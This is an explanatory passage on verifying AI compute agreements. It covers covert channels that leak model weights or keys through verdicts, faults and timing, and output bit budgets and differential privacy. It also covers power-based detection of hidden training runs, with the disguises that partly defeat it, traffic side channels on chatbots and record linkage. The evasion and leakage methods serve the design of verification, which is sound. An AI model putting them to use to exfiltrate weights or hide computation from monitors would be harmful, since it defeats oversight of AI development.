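| One gigabyte of a model's intermediate results | 8 billion bits | One release | Under 3 years |

The figure for the report is an upper limit, because a message that used all of it would look like gibberish and the operator would notice. But a thief could hide a shorter message in normal sentences. If a report has 100 places where either of two words would do, those choices can carry 100 bits. A form with ten multiple-choice questions and four options each leaves no wording to choose and can carry only 20 bits.

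Intermediate results are much harder to police because they are long lists of numbers, which a person cannot check by reading. An array of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, and a large model produces many such arrays for every token.

A single daily verdict is the safest option for the operator, but it may not be very useful. If honest records fail the test once in 1,000 times, a daily sample of 1,000 honest records will include at least one failure on about 63% of days. The two sides could have the computer report "fail" only when at least five records fail, which would happen by chance about once every nine months. But then an operator could have a few forbidden records in each day's sample without being caught.

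### Large files and small secrets

Limiting how much information may leave the analysis computer protects model weights well because they are large. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 one-bit verdicts a day, sending out that many bits would take 8 billion days, or about 22 million years.

AI companies have begun to use the same idea. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Stealing the weights would require moving so much data that security systems could notice and block the transfer. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough to make unnoticed theft very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of its network.

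At the same rate of 1,000 verdicts a day, a test built to leak one bit of a 256-bit key with each verdict would leak the whole key in about six hours. Comparing the results of several machines would not expose the leak, because each machine would run the same test correctly and get the same answers.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, explain why a limit on the average rate does little to protect short secrets. In one of their examples, a link takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two to send the next, then four, and so on. Its long-run average rate is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message in 15 units of time. They propose a "small message criterion" that also covers how long the secret is, how quickly it could leak, and how garbled it could be and still pose a threat.

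If the operator replaced a key every hour, a thief who needed six hours to extract it would get a key that no longer worked. But the operator can't replace a customer's name or medical history, and names, like keys, are short. Given an alphabetical list of a million customers, the verifier could find out who typed a certain prompt with 20 yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the person was in the first half of the names that remained.

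Rowstron's AI auditor has a limit on questions for this reason. With 40 questions per session and four possible answers to each, a session can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron's conclusion that nobody could reconstruct a 256-bit key is true for one session, but three sessions could reveal 240 bits. That would leave 65,536 possible keys, which an ordinary computer could try very quickly. The limit would therefore have to cover all sessions together.

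*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running total of how much information its answers may have leaked. In its tests, a small AI model answered questions about private documents with help from a cloud model, and 48 of the questions were attempts to extract a six-digit code, which contains about 20 bits. With no limit on this total, the system revealed the code 46 times. With a limit of about 6 bits or about 23 bits, one version of the system never revealed it. The 6-bit limit came with a fairly weak mathematical guarantee, which allowed up to a 34% chance of a leak. The 23-bit limit guaranteed nothing because it was larger than the code itself.

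Some secrets, such as whether a state's defence ministry used a particular model last week, fit into a single bit, so no limit above zero on the amount of information leaving the computer could protect them. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that operators monitor the content of what leaves as well as the quantity. The agreement would also have to limit the purpose of the analysis, so that each result answers a permitted question about records the agreement covers. The operator can check this only by examining the test that produced the result, because a "pass" from a test built to leak secrets looks the same as any other "pass".

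### What an honest verdict reveals

An honest verdict usually reveals much less than one bit, because the verifier can mostly guess it beforehand. In information theory, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a surprising message carries more than an expected one. If one record in 1,000 fails, a "fail" carries about 10 bits and a "pass" only 0.0014. The average is

H = −0.999 × log₂ 0.999 − 0.001 × log₂ 0.001 ≈ 0.011 bits

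At that rate, 1,000 honest verdicts reveal about 11 bits in total, and it would take about three weeks to reveal as many bits as a 256-bit key contains. This calculation assumes that the test's results depend only on whether records break the rules. A dishonest test could fail about half the records, using the bits of the key to determine which ones, and each verdict would then reveal a full bit.

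The operator would notice if half its records suddenly failed. But a thief could keep the failure rate normal by designing the test to fail just one record a day and using the choice of record as the message. With 1,000 records to choose from, each day's choice carries about 10 bits, so the thief would have the whole key in 26 days. Watching the failure rate slows the thief down, but the operator still needs to read the test.

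### Checking each release

Before a result leaves, the operator can check several things:

- **Format.** The message must have the agreed length and order, and any hashes in it must come from the verifier's list of challenges.
- **Accuracy.** The result must match the one from the operator's own machine.
- **Timing.** A machine that can choose any second within a minute to send its result can signal almost six bits. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for instance 20 minutes, but has not implemented this.
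- **Running total.** The release must not take the total number of bits above the agreed limit.

These checks do not cover physical leaks such as radio signals, which the shielding around the room has to stop.

### Faults and refusals as signals

When the machines disagree, no result leaves, but the verifier notices that a result is missing. The verifier's machine could therefore leak a bit of the model's weights by giving a wrong answer whenever that bit was 1.

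*Quid-Pro-Quo-tocols*, by Huang, Katz and Evans, studies a similar problem. In its method, two parties run a secret calculation twice, swapping roles, and compare the results. The paper proves that a cheat can learn at most one extra bit each time. To learn a full bit on average, the cheat has to make the comparison fail half the time, and each failure alerts the other side. The chance of learning ten bits this way without a single failure is 1 in 1,024. A more cautious cheat could make the comparison fail only in a rare case, such as when one particular customer appears in the data. The other side would seldom notice, but the cheat would usually learn very little.

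An attacker can also cause a fault from outside. *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes an attack on devices, such as smart cards, that check their results before releasing them. The attacker briefly disturbs one step of a computation and observes only whether the device still gives a correct answer. If that step affects the answer only when a secret bit is 1, a correct answer reveals that the bit is 0.

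Some faults in the analysis room would be innocent, since memory errors and software bugs can also make machines disagree. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a limit on faults and become suspicious only when the number exceeds it. The design does not set the limit, since tests would first have to show how often innocent faults occur.

Suppose innocent faults affect one check in 10,000 and the verifier makes 30,000 checks a month. An average month would have three faults. With a budget of five, innocent faults alone would exceed the budget about one month in 12. With a budget of eight, that would happen about once in 20 years.

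But a larger budget lets a thief leak more information. Cankaya counts one bit for each deliberate fault, and the choice of which check to spoil can carry even more. Five faults placed anywhere among 30,000 checks could carry about 67 bits a month, and eight could carry about 104. If all results were released together once a day, five faults spread over 30 releases could carry only about 17 bits. But each accidental fault would then delay 1,000 results instead of one.

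The two sides could also add random faults to mask the signal, but this slows the system. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database that accepts a change only if all its users agree, so a spy among them can send a secret bit by refusing. By their formula, if 15 users each refused at random 10% of the time, an honest change would need almost five attempts on average, and a spy could still send about 0.15 bits per attempt.

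An operator's refusals also reveal information. If the operator blocked only "fail" results, the verifier could treat every blocked result as a failure. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could presume that an uncooperative party has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An operator with a genuine objection to a test should therefore raise it before the test runs, when nobody knows the result.

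### Adding noise to totals

Verifiers sometimes need totals instead of verdicts. For example, a regulator might want to know how many people asked a chatbot for medical advice last month. But two exact totals together can expose someone. If the total is 4,213 for all users and 4,212 for all users except Anna, then Anna asked for medical advice.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number, called noise, to each total. The computer might release 4,206 and 4,219, and the difference would reveal almost nothing about Anna. The strength of the protection depends on a number called the privacy loss, ε (epsilon). For every possible set of answers, the method must satisfy

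P(answer with Anna's data) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without Anna's data)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.1, no answer is more than about 10.5% likelier with Anna's data than without it. When each person adds at most one to the total, noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough. Here that is about ten, which makes little difference to a total of 4,213.

According to NIST, differential privacy is relatively mature, and large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully. However, a lack of standards can make it difficult to use well. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations on how to judge the promises that software sellers make about differential privacy.

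Privacy loss adds up over repeated questions. If the verifier asked for the same total 100 times and got fresh noise each time, it could average the answers and cut the typical error from about ten to about one. In the simplest accounting, 100 questions with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10. Some combination of answers could then be up to 22,000 times more likely with Anna's data than without it, which is hardly any protection. More careful accounting can give a lower combined ε, but the total still grows with each question.

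The two sides would therefore set a total budget for ε. If the budget was 1, the computer would stop answering new questions after ten with an ε of 0.1 each. It could still repeat an old answer as often as the verifier liked, because a repeated answer contains no new information.

Noise would also complicate the comparison between machines. If each machine generated its own random numbers, their results would rarely match, and a machine rigged to leak secrets could encode them in its numbers. The operator and the verifier could instead generate the numbers together, as they do for the network tap, but the verifier must not learn the resulting numbers, or it could subtract the noise.

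The two sides must also decide whom or what the noise should hide. Noise of about ten can hide one person in a count of people, but in a count of requests it could not hide a customer who had sent 5,000. It would not hide the operator's total sales in either case, so the operator might still object to releasing the count.

Differential privacy does not suit a verdict on a single workload, because it makes the answer depend very little on any one record, and the verdict has to depend on that workload's record. With an ε of 0.1, a yes-or-no verdict on one record could be right only about 52.5% of the time. Being right 99.9% of the time would require an ε of about 6.9. A "fail" would then be 999 times as likely for a forbidden job as for a permitted one, so the noise would hide almost nothing from the verifier.

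## What combined records reveal that separate ones do not

An output limit covers only what leaves the analysis computer, and a verifier has other sources too, which may include its own power meters, the operator's declarations, company announcements and records from other sites. By combining two of these, it can learn things it could not learn from either one alone, just as two totals together revealed that Anna had asked for medical advice.

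In the extreme case, each record alone reveals nothing about the secret. For example, a company might want to hide whether it trained a model last month. The answer is S, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The company flips a coin and records the result as a bit, X. It then chooses a second bit, Y, so that X + Y = S, with 1 + 1 counting as 0.

| X (coin flip) | Y | X + Y = S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (no training) |
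| 1 | 1 | 0 (no training) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (training) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (training) |

X is a random bit, and so is Y, because Y is 1 half the time whatever the answer is. Someone who sees only one of them learns nothing about the answer, but someone who sees both can add them to get it.

Information theory describes this with mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

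I(S; X) = H(S) − H(S | X)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the answer beforehand, which is one bit if yes and no are equally likely. H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X. For the two bits above,

I(S; X) = 0, I(S; Y) = 0, but I(S; X, Y) = 1 bit

An operator therefore cannot tell whether a record is safe to share by examining that record alone. Capping the number of bits still works, because Y is one bit long and cannot reveal more than one bit, whatever else the verifier has. But a month of power readings contains far more than a few bits, and readings from the verifier's own meter never pass through the analysis computer.

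### Counting chip-hours

Comparing power readings with declarations, which Baker and colleagues call "compute accounting", is a check that depends on joining records.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can provide at most 7.2 million chip-hours over 30 days. The operator declares jobs that used 6.3 million chip-hours, and power readings imply that the chips were busy for about 7.0 million, give or take 5%. Neither figure is suspicious by itself, because chips can stand idle or need repairs, and a busy site breaks no rule. Subtracting the declared figure from the power estimate leaves about 0.7 million chip-hours that no declared job explains, equal to about 970 chips running all month.

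With the 5% margin, the chips could have been busy for between 6.65 million chip-hours and the site's maximum of 7.2 million. The unexplained work would therefore occupy between about 490 and 1,250 chips full-time. If the operator had declared 6.8 million chip-hours, the gap of 0.2 million would have been within the margin and the verifier would have learned very little.

A gap of 0.7 million chip-hours could represent enough computation to put a training run just over the strict limit in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) gives the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 as 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, which Baker and colleagues say is common in training, the missing hours amount to about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such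 as non-AI work on the chips.

A verifier can check how many operations a declared job needed, but to convert them into chip-hours it has to assume how efficiently the chips ran. According to Baker and colleagues, AI chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed. A training run of 1.12 × 10^25 operations would take 6.3 million chip-hours on H100s running at 50% of their peak speed. If the verifier assumed 55%, it would calculate only 5.7 million, and an honest operator would appear to be hiding 0.6 million chip-hours of work. If the verifier assumed too low an efficiency, it would attribute hidden work to the declared job. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best efficiency that is achievable in practice, and helping operators to reach it.

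Electricity companies already use a similar subtraction to find theft. The power that enters a branch of the grid should equal the total on the customers' meters plus small losses, so a larger gap suggests someone is taking power without a meter. Parshall reports that cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, with roughly 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility BC Hydro compared readings from around 9,000 devices and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

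Parshall estimates that each of those sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100 chips with their cooling, and therefore proposes using grid readings to search for undeclared chips. At a one-megawatt substation meter, ordinary equipment causes daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts, larger than the 26 kilowatts the chips would add. But on data from the California Institute of Technology's campus, comparing meters at several levels of the network reduced the typical background noise to between 3.6 and 5.3 kilowatts, low enough for a 26-kilowatt jump to stand out even in the daytime.

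The size of an electrical load does not show what the power is used for. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, looks like the load of many other large customers. They recommend using power readings alongside satellite images. A plain building that draws 10 megawatts is worth visiting, even though plain buildings and 10-megawatt loads are each common.

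### What a rival could learn from the same figures

A competitor or a hostile government could do the same subtraction for its own purposes. From the site with 10,000 chips, it might learn the following:

- The chips were busy about 97% of the time, so the company probably could not take on a large new customer without buying or renting more chips.
- Frequent power readings could show when a training run started and stopped. A competitor that saw a three-month run end might expect a new model soon and bring forward its own launch.
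- If the declarations separated training from answering customers, the rival could estimate customer demand and see whether it was growing. With the company's published prices, it could make a rough guess at revenue.
- If the unexplained 970 chips belonged to a classified government project, the rival would learn roughly how large the project was.

Grid records can expose private individuals too. Parshall notes that Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kilowatts.

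The two sides could reduce these leaks by doing the subtraction inside the analysis computer and releasing only whether the gap exceeded an agreed size. The verifier would then have to give up its live view of the meters. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar compromise based on nuclear inspections, in which inspectors read the devices on site while the owner supervises.

### How much work can power readings rule out?

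The 5% margin in the example would be difficult to achieve because a meter measures energy, and chips use very different amounts of energy for different calculations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia A100 chips. Most of the difference came from the number format (how many bits the chip used for each number). The values of the numbers also changed the energy per operation by a factor of almost two.

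Kimpson and colleagues then calculated the most hidden work a chip could do while remaining consistent with its power readings and declared work. The table shows this amount as a share of the work the chip could do in the same time using the declared number format. Each row adds to the knowledge assumed in the rows above.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work the readings allow |
|---|---|
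| The total energy, the declared work and its number format | 116% |
| How much energy the declared work needs, from running it again | 34% |
| That any hidden work costs at least as much energy as the layers of a real language model that the researchers tested | 7.1% |
| That the chip was already loaded and in use, so its background power was within a narrower range | 5.9% |

The first figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. It is a worst case that no real chip may be able to reach. In a test on a real chip, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of its capacity without contradicting the energy reading. The true limit for a verifier who knows only what is in the first row is therefore between 41% and 116%, so power readings are a weak check on the amount of work.

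Combining these records with a rerun of the declared work helps a great deal, but only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. No method for checking clock speed is ready to use, and without one the limit stays at about 100%. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the hidden work and the state of the chip, which an operator might not satisfy.

Even 5.9% would be 590 of the 10,000 chips in the example, if the figure applied to a whole data centre. Kimpson and colleagues have not shown that it does. They measured single chips of one type and read the energy from the chips' own sensors, whereas a verifier would use an outside meter that also measures the energy used by cooling and other equipment.

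### Recognising a training run

Power readings seem more useful for identifying what kind of work is running. When many chips train a model together, they pause their calculations about once a second to exchange results. Their power use drops by around 30% during each pause, so the group's total power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Chips that answer customers' requests normally have no shared rhythm.

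Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote a program that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, it detected training in at least 96% of five-minute periods when the operator was not trying to hide it, and wrongly flagged 1% of periods without a main training run.

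The researchers also tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the program still detected 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more computing.

All of these detection rates come from a computer model of a data centre, because companies keep readings from real ones private. The part of the model that represents ordinary chatbot work has been checked the least. The program detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other repetitive work, such as processing a large batch of stored requests, might also trigger it.

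The operator's declaration can help resolve this uncertainty. A strong rhythm is normal if the operator declared a training run but suspicious if it declared only chatbot work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this kind of comparison on an Nvidia H200 chip. A sensor clamped around one of the chip's power cables recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small model with 168 million parameters.

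Kimpson's program learned only what the declared activities (reading prompts, writing answers and idling) looked like, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training disguised in any of five ways. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden among chatbot work, typically within three seconds.

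*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an earlier approach, in which a program was trained on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. The study used recordings from 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and according to Kimpson the program was 97% accurate on unfamiliar types of model. It was much less reliable against one disguise it had not seen before, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a second test. Kimpson's method avoids some of that problem because it does not need to learn from examples of cheating.

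The monitor needs a complete and honest record of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. With a recording from only one day, a simpler version of the monitor flagged 29% of ordinary answer-writing on other days. If the recordings contain hidden training, the monitor can miss later training without any warning. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions, and test the monitor with work they know to be training.

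An alarm also means only that the chip did something undeclared. Test programs that did no AI work still kept the alarm on 99.8% of the time. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was answering requests for less than half an hour of that, so the false-alarm rate during chatbot work could be as high as six an hour. Nobody knows yet how well the method would work at a large site that runs hundreds of different jobs.

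### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Traffic records can expose customers even if nobody can read the messages. Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's answer, but usually not the size of each packet or the time between packets. Many chatbots send answers a few words at a time, so these sizes and times depend closely on the text. *NetEcho* (2025) explains how an eavesdropper can use them to estimate the number and length of the tokens in an answer.

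In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this reveals about a conversation's subject. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained programs to pick out the money-laundering questions from the encrypted answers. For 17 of the models, the best program scored above 97%, where 100% means it ranked every money-laundering question above every unrelated one.

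A real eavesdropper would have a harder task, because few people ask about any one subject. McDonald and Bar Or estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, a program could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations for 17 models without falsely flagging any others. They extrapolated from a smaller experiment, so the program could do worse on real traffic.

Combining packet sizes and times improved results for some models. For Claude 3 Haiku, one program scored 80.1% with sizes alone, 80.0% with times alone and 91.2% with both. For Mistral Large, the same program scored 100% with sizes alone, so adding times could not raise its score.

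Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found a similar effect with ten open models that they ran themselves. Their programs tried to sort prompts into six types, such as summaries, computer code and mathematics, using only the encrypted answers. The programs were right 55.4% of the time with timing alone, 49.1% with packet sizes alone, and 67.4% with all the available measurements, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

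Researchers recorded the traffic of teams of AI agents working on ten types of task. In one arrangement, a program identified the type of task 66.5% of the time from one agent's traffic and 84.3% of the time from the traffic of up to four agents. An operator that assessed each agent's traffic separately would underestimate how much the combined traffic reveals.

Adding up the leaks from separate records, which gave too low a figure for the coin flips, can also give too high a figure. Pouryousef and colleagues measured how much information the traffic contained about which of the ten models was answering. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The number of bytes in each burst of packets provided an estimated 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets provided 1.68. These add up to 4.70 bits, so at least 1.38 bits must have been counted twice. To find the total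 leak, an operator has to measure the combined records.

AI companies can make these patterns harder to read. After McDonald and Bar Or warned them, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding filler text of random length to their models' answers. For one model, this reduced the program's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

A log of packet sizes and times is therefore sensitive even without the messages. The network tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose would avoid most of this problem by hiding the original timing and giving the verifier hashes that each cover many packets. But each hash covers a fixed number of packets, so the number of hashes per day would probably show how much traffic the site handled. If the operator also shared the public version of its manifest, the verifier could use the labels to see how much of that traffic was chatbot answers, and so estimate customer demand without reading any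 messages.

### One customer and three providers

Some violations show up only when several companies' records are combined. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule requires approval for any training run above 10^26 operations. A developer splits one run across three cloud providers and performs 4 × 10^25 operations at each, about what 10,400 H100s could do in 90 days at half their peak speed. Each provider checks its own records and correctly reports that the customer is below the threshold, but the run's total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, 20% above the threshold.

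The providers first have to realise they share a customer, which can be difficult if it uses subsidiaries with different names. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend checking company filings, which can reveal hidden ownership. They also suggest auditing how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to customers. They think such audits could start within about a year, but rate them as only moderately effective and relatively invasive.

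The total is also misleading if the developer trained three separate models, because each would be under the threshold. Hashes could help the verifier tell whether the jobs trained one model or several. If the hash of the weights at the end of the first job matches the hash at the start of the second, the second job continued the first. Each hash looks like a random string, so a provider would learn nothing from its own. A developer can also train one model at several sites at once, with the sites exchanging updates from time to time. The verifier would then probably have to look for matching updates in the traffic records of all three providers.

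The joined records would also reveal how much computing the developer buys and how it divides its business among the three competing providers. The providers could limit this by using secure multi-party computation to calculate the total, but finding out whether three jobs trained the same model would require a more complicated comparison.

### Why removing names is not enough

Even if customers' names are removed before anyone joins the records, someone can often put them back by matching the remaining details with another dataset, a method known as linkage.

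In the best-known case, from the 1990s, a Massachusetts agency released hospital records of state employees after removing their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the Cambridge voter list for $20 and compared it with the hospital records. Six people on the list had the same date of birth as the state's governor. Three were men, and only one of them lived in the governor's postal area, so Sweeney could identify his hospital records.

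Sweeney later estimated in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got 63%.

Counting bits of information shows why a few details can be enough to identify someone. Picking one person out of 248 million, the US population in 1990, takes about 28 bits. A date of birth can provide almost 15 bits, a postal area about 15, and sex one. The total of about 31 is more than enough on average, but some people share all three details because the population is not spread evenly across the possible combinations.

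Companies are easier to identify than people because there are fewer of them. Picking one out of a cloud provider's 500 customers takes about nine bits of information, and a job's start date can provide up to 8.5. Suppose a provider shares a log without names, and one line shows a job that used 4,096 chips from 3 March to 21 April. If a developer later announces that it trained its new model on 4,096 chips in seven weeks that spring, anyone with the log can match the two. If the log uses the same code number for all of a customer's jobs, the match also exposes the developer's other jobs in the log.

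The provider could make the log less exact, for example by rounding 4,096 chips to 4,000 and giving only the month. That makes matching harder, but it also makes the accounts less accurate. The rounding alone would remove about 113,000 chip-hours from this job. Adding noise, as in differential privacy, has the same drawback, because enough noise to hide one customer would also hide whether that customer had passed the threshold.

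Replacing each name with its hash doesn't work either, because a company's name is as easy to guess as any other short record. Adding a secret random number before hashing would prevent this, but the three providers would have to use the same number for their hashes of the same customer to match. Anyone who had that number could work out all the names.

A safer option is to leave the names in, match the records inside an analysis computer, and release only whether any customer has passed the threshold. That computer would hold all three providers' customer lists.

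## Who may combine the records

If a computer matches three cloud providers' customer lists, people must still decide which lists go in, what question it answers and who receives the answer. Researchers have designed the machine in far more detail than the institution that would run it. Baker and colleagues explain how to verify an agreement but set aside which organisations should do it. Cankaya describes the links that would carry hashes and verdicts to the verifier, then asks readers, "Where is this entity?" and mentions the possibility of a representative of the verifier in or near the operator's building.

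Harack and colleagues take no position on whether states need an international institution. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain kinds of AI research, but treats the design of the body in charge as mainly a political question.

### The candidates

Each candidate could find some violations that the others would miss, and each could misuse what it learned.

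| Who combines the records | What it could learn | How it could abuse this | What might go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival state | The agreed results, which it can compare with its own intelligence | Choose military targets or help its own companies compete | Violations that only secret intelligence would lead anyone to look for |
| A joint commission of both states | Whatever both sides submit | Either side could leak the other's data or block a comparison | Mismatches between the two sides' accounts |
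| An international body | Findings from every member state | Staff could pass secrets to their home governments | A training run split among several countries |
| A neutral third party | Data that the rivals would not show each other | Sell secrets, or threaten to close the facility | Violations in records too sensitive to give to a rival |
| A domestic regulator | The records of every company in the country | Spy on citizens, favour some companies, or hide the government's own violations | A run split among domestic cloud providers |
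| Nobody outside the machine | Only the agreed answer | Those who approve the programs could allow an overly broad search | Violations in records that no institution may hold |

A rival state has a strong motive to look for cheating. Baker and colleagues add that a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities. But operators would more easily believe that a third party was acting in good faith. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. That might reassure the interviewees, although the findings would still go to the rival government.

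Argentina and Brazil have had a joint nuclear inspection agency since 1991, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's sites. A joint commission for AI could compare one country's export records with the other's declarations. For example, if American companies reported selling 50,000 chips to Chinese operators, and those operators declared only 42,000, the commission would know to look for the other 8,000. But half its members would work for the government under suspicion. Argentina and Brazil also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so a deadlock in the joint agency would not leave their nuclear material unchecked.

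An international body could check operators directly or check only whether each country's regulator was doing its job. Harack and colleagues compare the indirect option with international oversight of aviation, shipping and finance. States could also send experts to review one another, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. Harack and colleagues expect operators to prefer indirect checks, which make it easier to protect secrets, and verifiers to prefer direct ones, which are more reliable.

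Indirect checks would have trouble detecting a training run split between countries. To detect one, the countries' regulators would have to exchange customers' identities or send them to a machine that could match them. A government that had ordered a violation could also tell its regulator not to report it.

A neutral third party could host the machine without being able to read the data. In the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, nothing enters or leaves unless both rivals agree. They argue that the host would gain little power, especially if several countries had such facilities, since no host could then threaten to shut down the only one.

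Each rival might also keep the right to erase or destroy the facility's memory if it feared an attack. A cheating operator could then destroy the evidence just before a comparison exposed the cheating. The verifier would still have its hashes and could demand the records again, so the agreement would have to require operators to keep their own copies until the comparison was finished.

A domestic regulator may already have legal power over the companies, but the public might not trust it with their conversations. Harack and colleagues suggest that the regulator build its own "neutral" facility and let industry and civil society groups inspect it. The regulator could then show that it cannot read private data. This would make it harder to spy on citizens, but foreign governments would still have reason to doubt a regulator's findings about its own state.

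The last option is to join the records only inside the machine and then erase them. In the scheme by Harack and colleagues, the neutral data centre deletes the operator's sensitive data after the checks. But erasing everything would create a loophole. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and a developer performs 2 × 10^25 a month for six months, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. A machine that erased everything at the end of each month would not detect the breach. To detect it, the machine would need to keep a running total for each model, preferably in encrypted form.

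Removing human readers would protect secrets from curious staff more than from the people who write the rules, because someone would still have to approve the machine's programs, and two governments could still agree to search their own citizens' records.

These options can be used together so that no institution needs a copy of all the records. A domestic regulator could add up computing within its country, a shared machine could match customers across borders, and an international body could receive only the names of customers above the limit.

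### Rules for joining records

Permission to test two sets of records separately should not include permission to compare them. Like the permission for a single test, a request to join records could specify the rule and the records it concerns, as well as who will receive the answer and when the joined copy will be deleted. An example of a narrow question is "Did any customer use more than 10^26 operations to train one model?" Asking "Which customers use more than one provider?" would instead produce a list that a rival could use to find sales leads.

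Several parties could have to approve each request. One way to enforce this is to encrypt the records and split the decryption key. A simple method uses a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and a trusted device picks the line

y = 7 + 5x

The device gives one party the point (1, 12), another (2, 17) and a third (3, 22). Any two of them can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7, which is the key. One party alone can draw infinitely many lines through its point, so it can't tell which is right. Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single point reveals nothing about the key. To require three parties instead of two, the device would use a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², which takes three points to determine.

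The number of approvals needed affects both abuse and obstruction. With five key holders, the possibilities are as follows.

| Approvals needed | How many holders could secretly agree to a forbidden join | How many holders could block a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Harack and colleagues discuss the same problem for systems that issue licences to run AI chips. If the rules require every key, each holder has a veto, and destroying one key stops the system permanently. Requiring fewer keys avoids this, but then it matters who holds them. If any three of five keys were enough and three of the holders were allies, they could open a rival's records whenever they liked.

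Each set of records should also have its own key. Otherwise, parties allowed to open March's records could use the same key to read April's. The records should be decrypted inside the analysis computer, so that nobody leaves with a readable copy. Under Cankaya's design, the operator would keep the records on its own site, and the machines there would run a join only after enough parties had signed the request.

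Dividing the analysis between separate teams can limit what any one person learns. For example, one team could examine power readings and another declarations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors show some sensitive information only to part of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

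But neither team would discover the 0.7 million unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example unless the machine compared their figures. If people had to examine the joined records themselves, Harack and colleagues suggest that anyone who did so might have to accept a ban of several years on working for a state or a major AI company. In an extreme case, they might have to live and work in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues consider that unworkable in most situations, but possible as a last resort if a major agreement would otherwise collapse.

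A log of every join would help expose misuse. Each entry could include the hash of the previous entry, so that removing or changing an old entry would break the chain. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each keep the latest hash. Cankaya suggests a related method in which the network taps would sign a single hash summarising many earlier ones. The verifier could then detect whether the operator had dropped some hashes on their way out.

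The log itself can reveal secrets. If it showed that a regulator had compared a company's records with an employee's complaint, the company would learn that an employee had complained. The regulator could record the comparison immediately in encrypted form and let the company read the entry after the investigation.

A joined copy should expire as soon as any of its source records does. If power readings expire after one year and declarations after five, a joined copy that lasted five years would preserve the power readings for four years too long. If an investigation needed some records for longer, the parties could approve an extension for those records alone.

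None of these rules can stop someone from comparing two results after they have left the machine. An official who receives a company's total computing one day and its training total the next can subtract the second from the first on paper. The review of each request therefore has to consider earlier releases, including releases to other agencies that might share them.

### Tips from insiders and intelligence agencies

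Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three additional layers of verification. These can provide evidence without any technical records, and can also direct the verifier to the right records.

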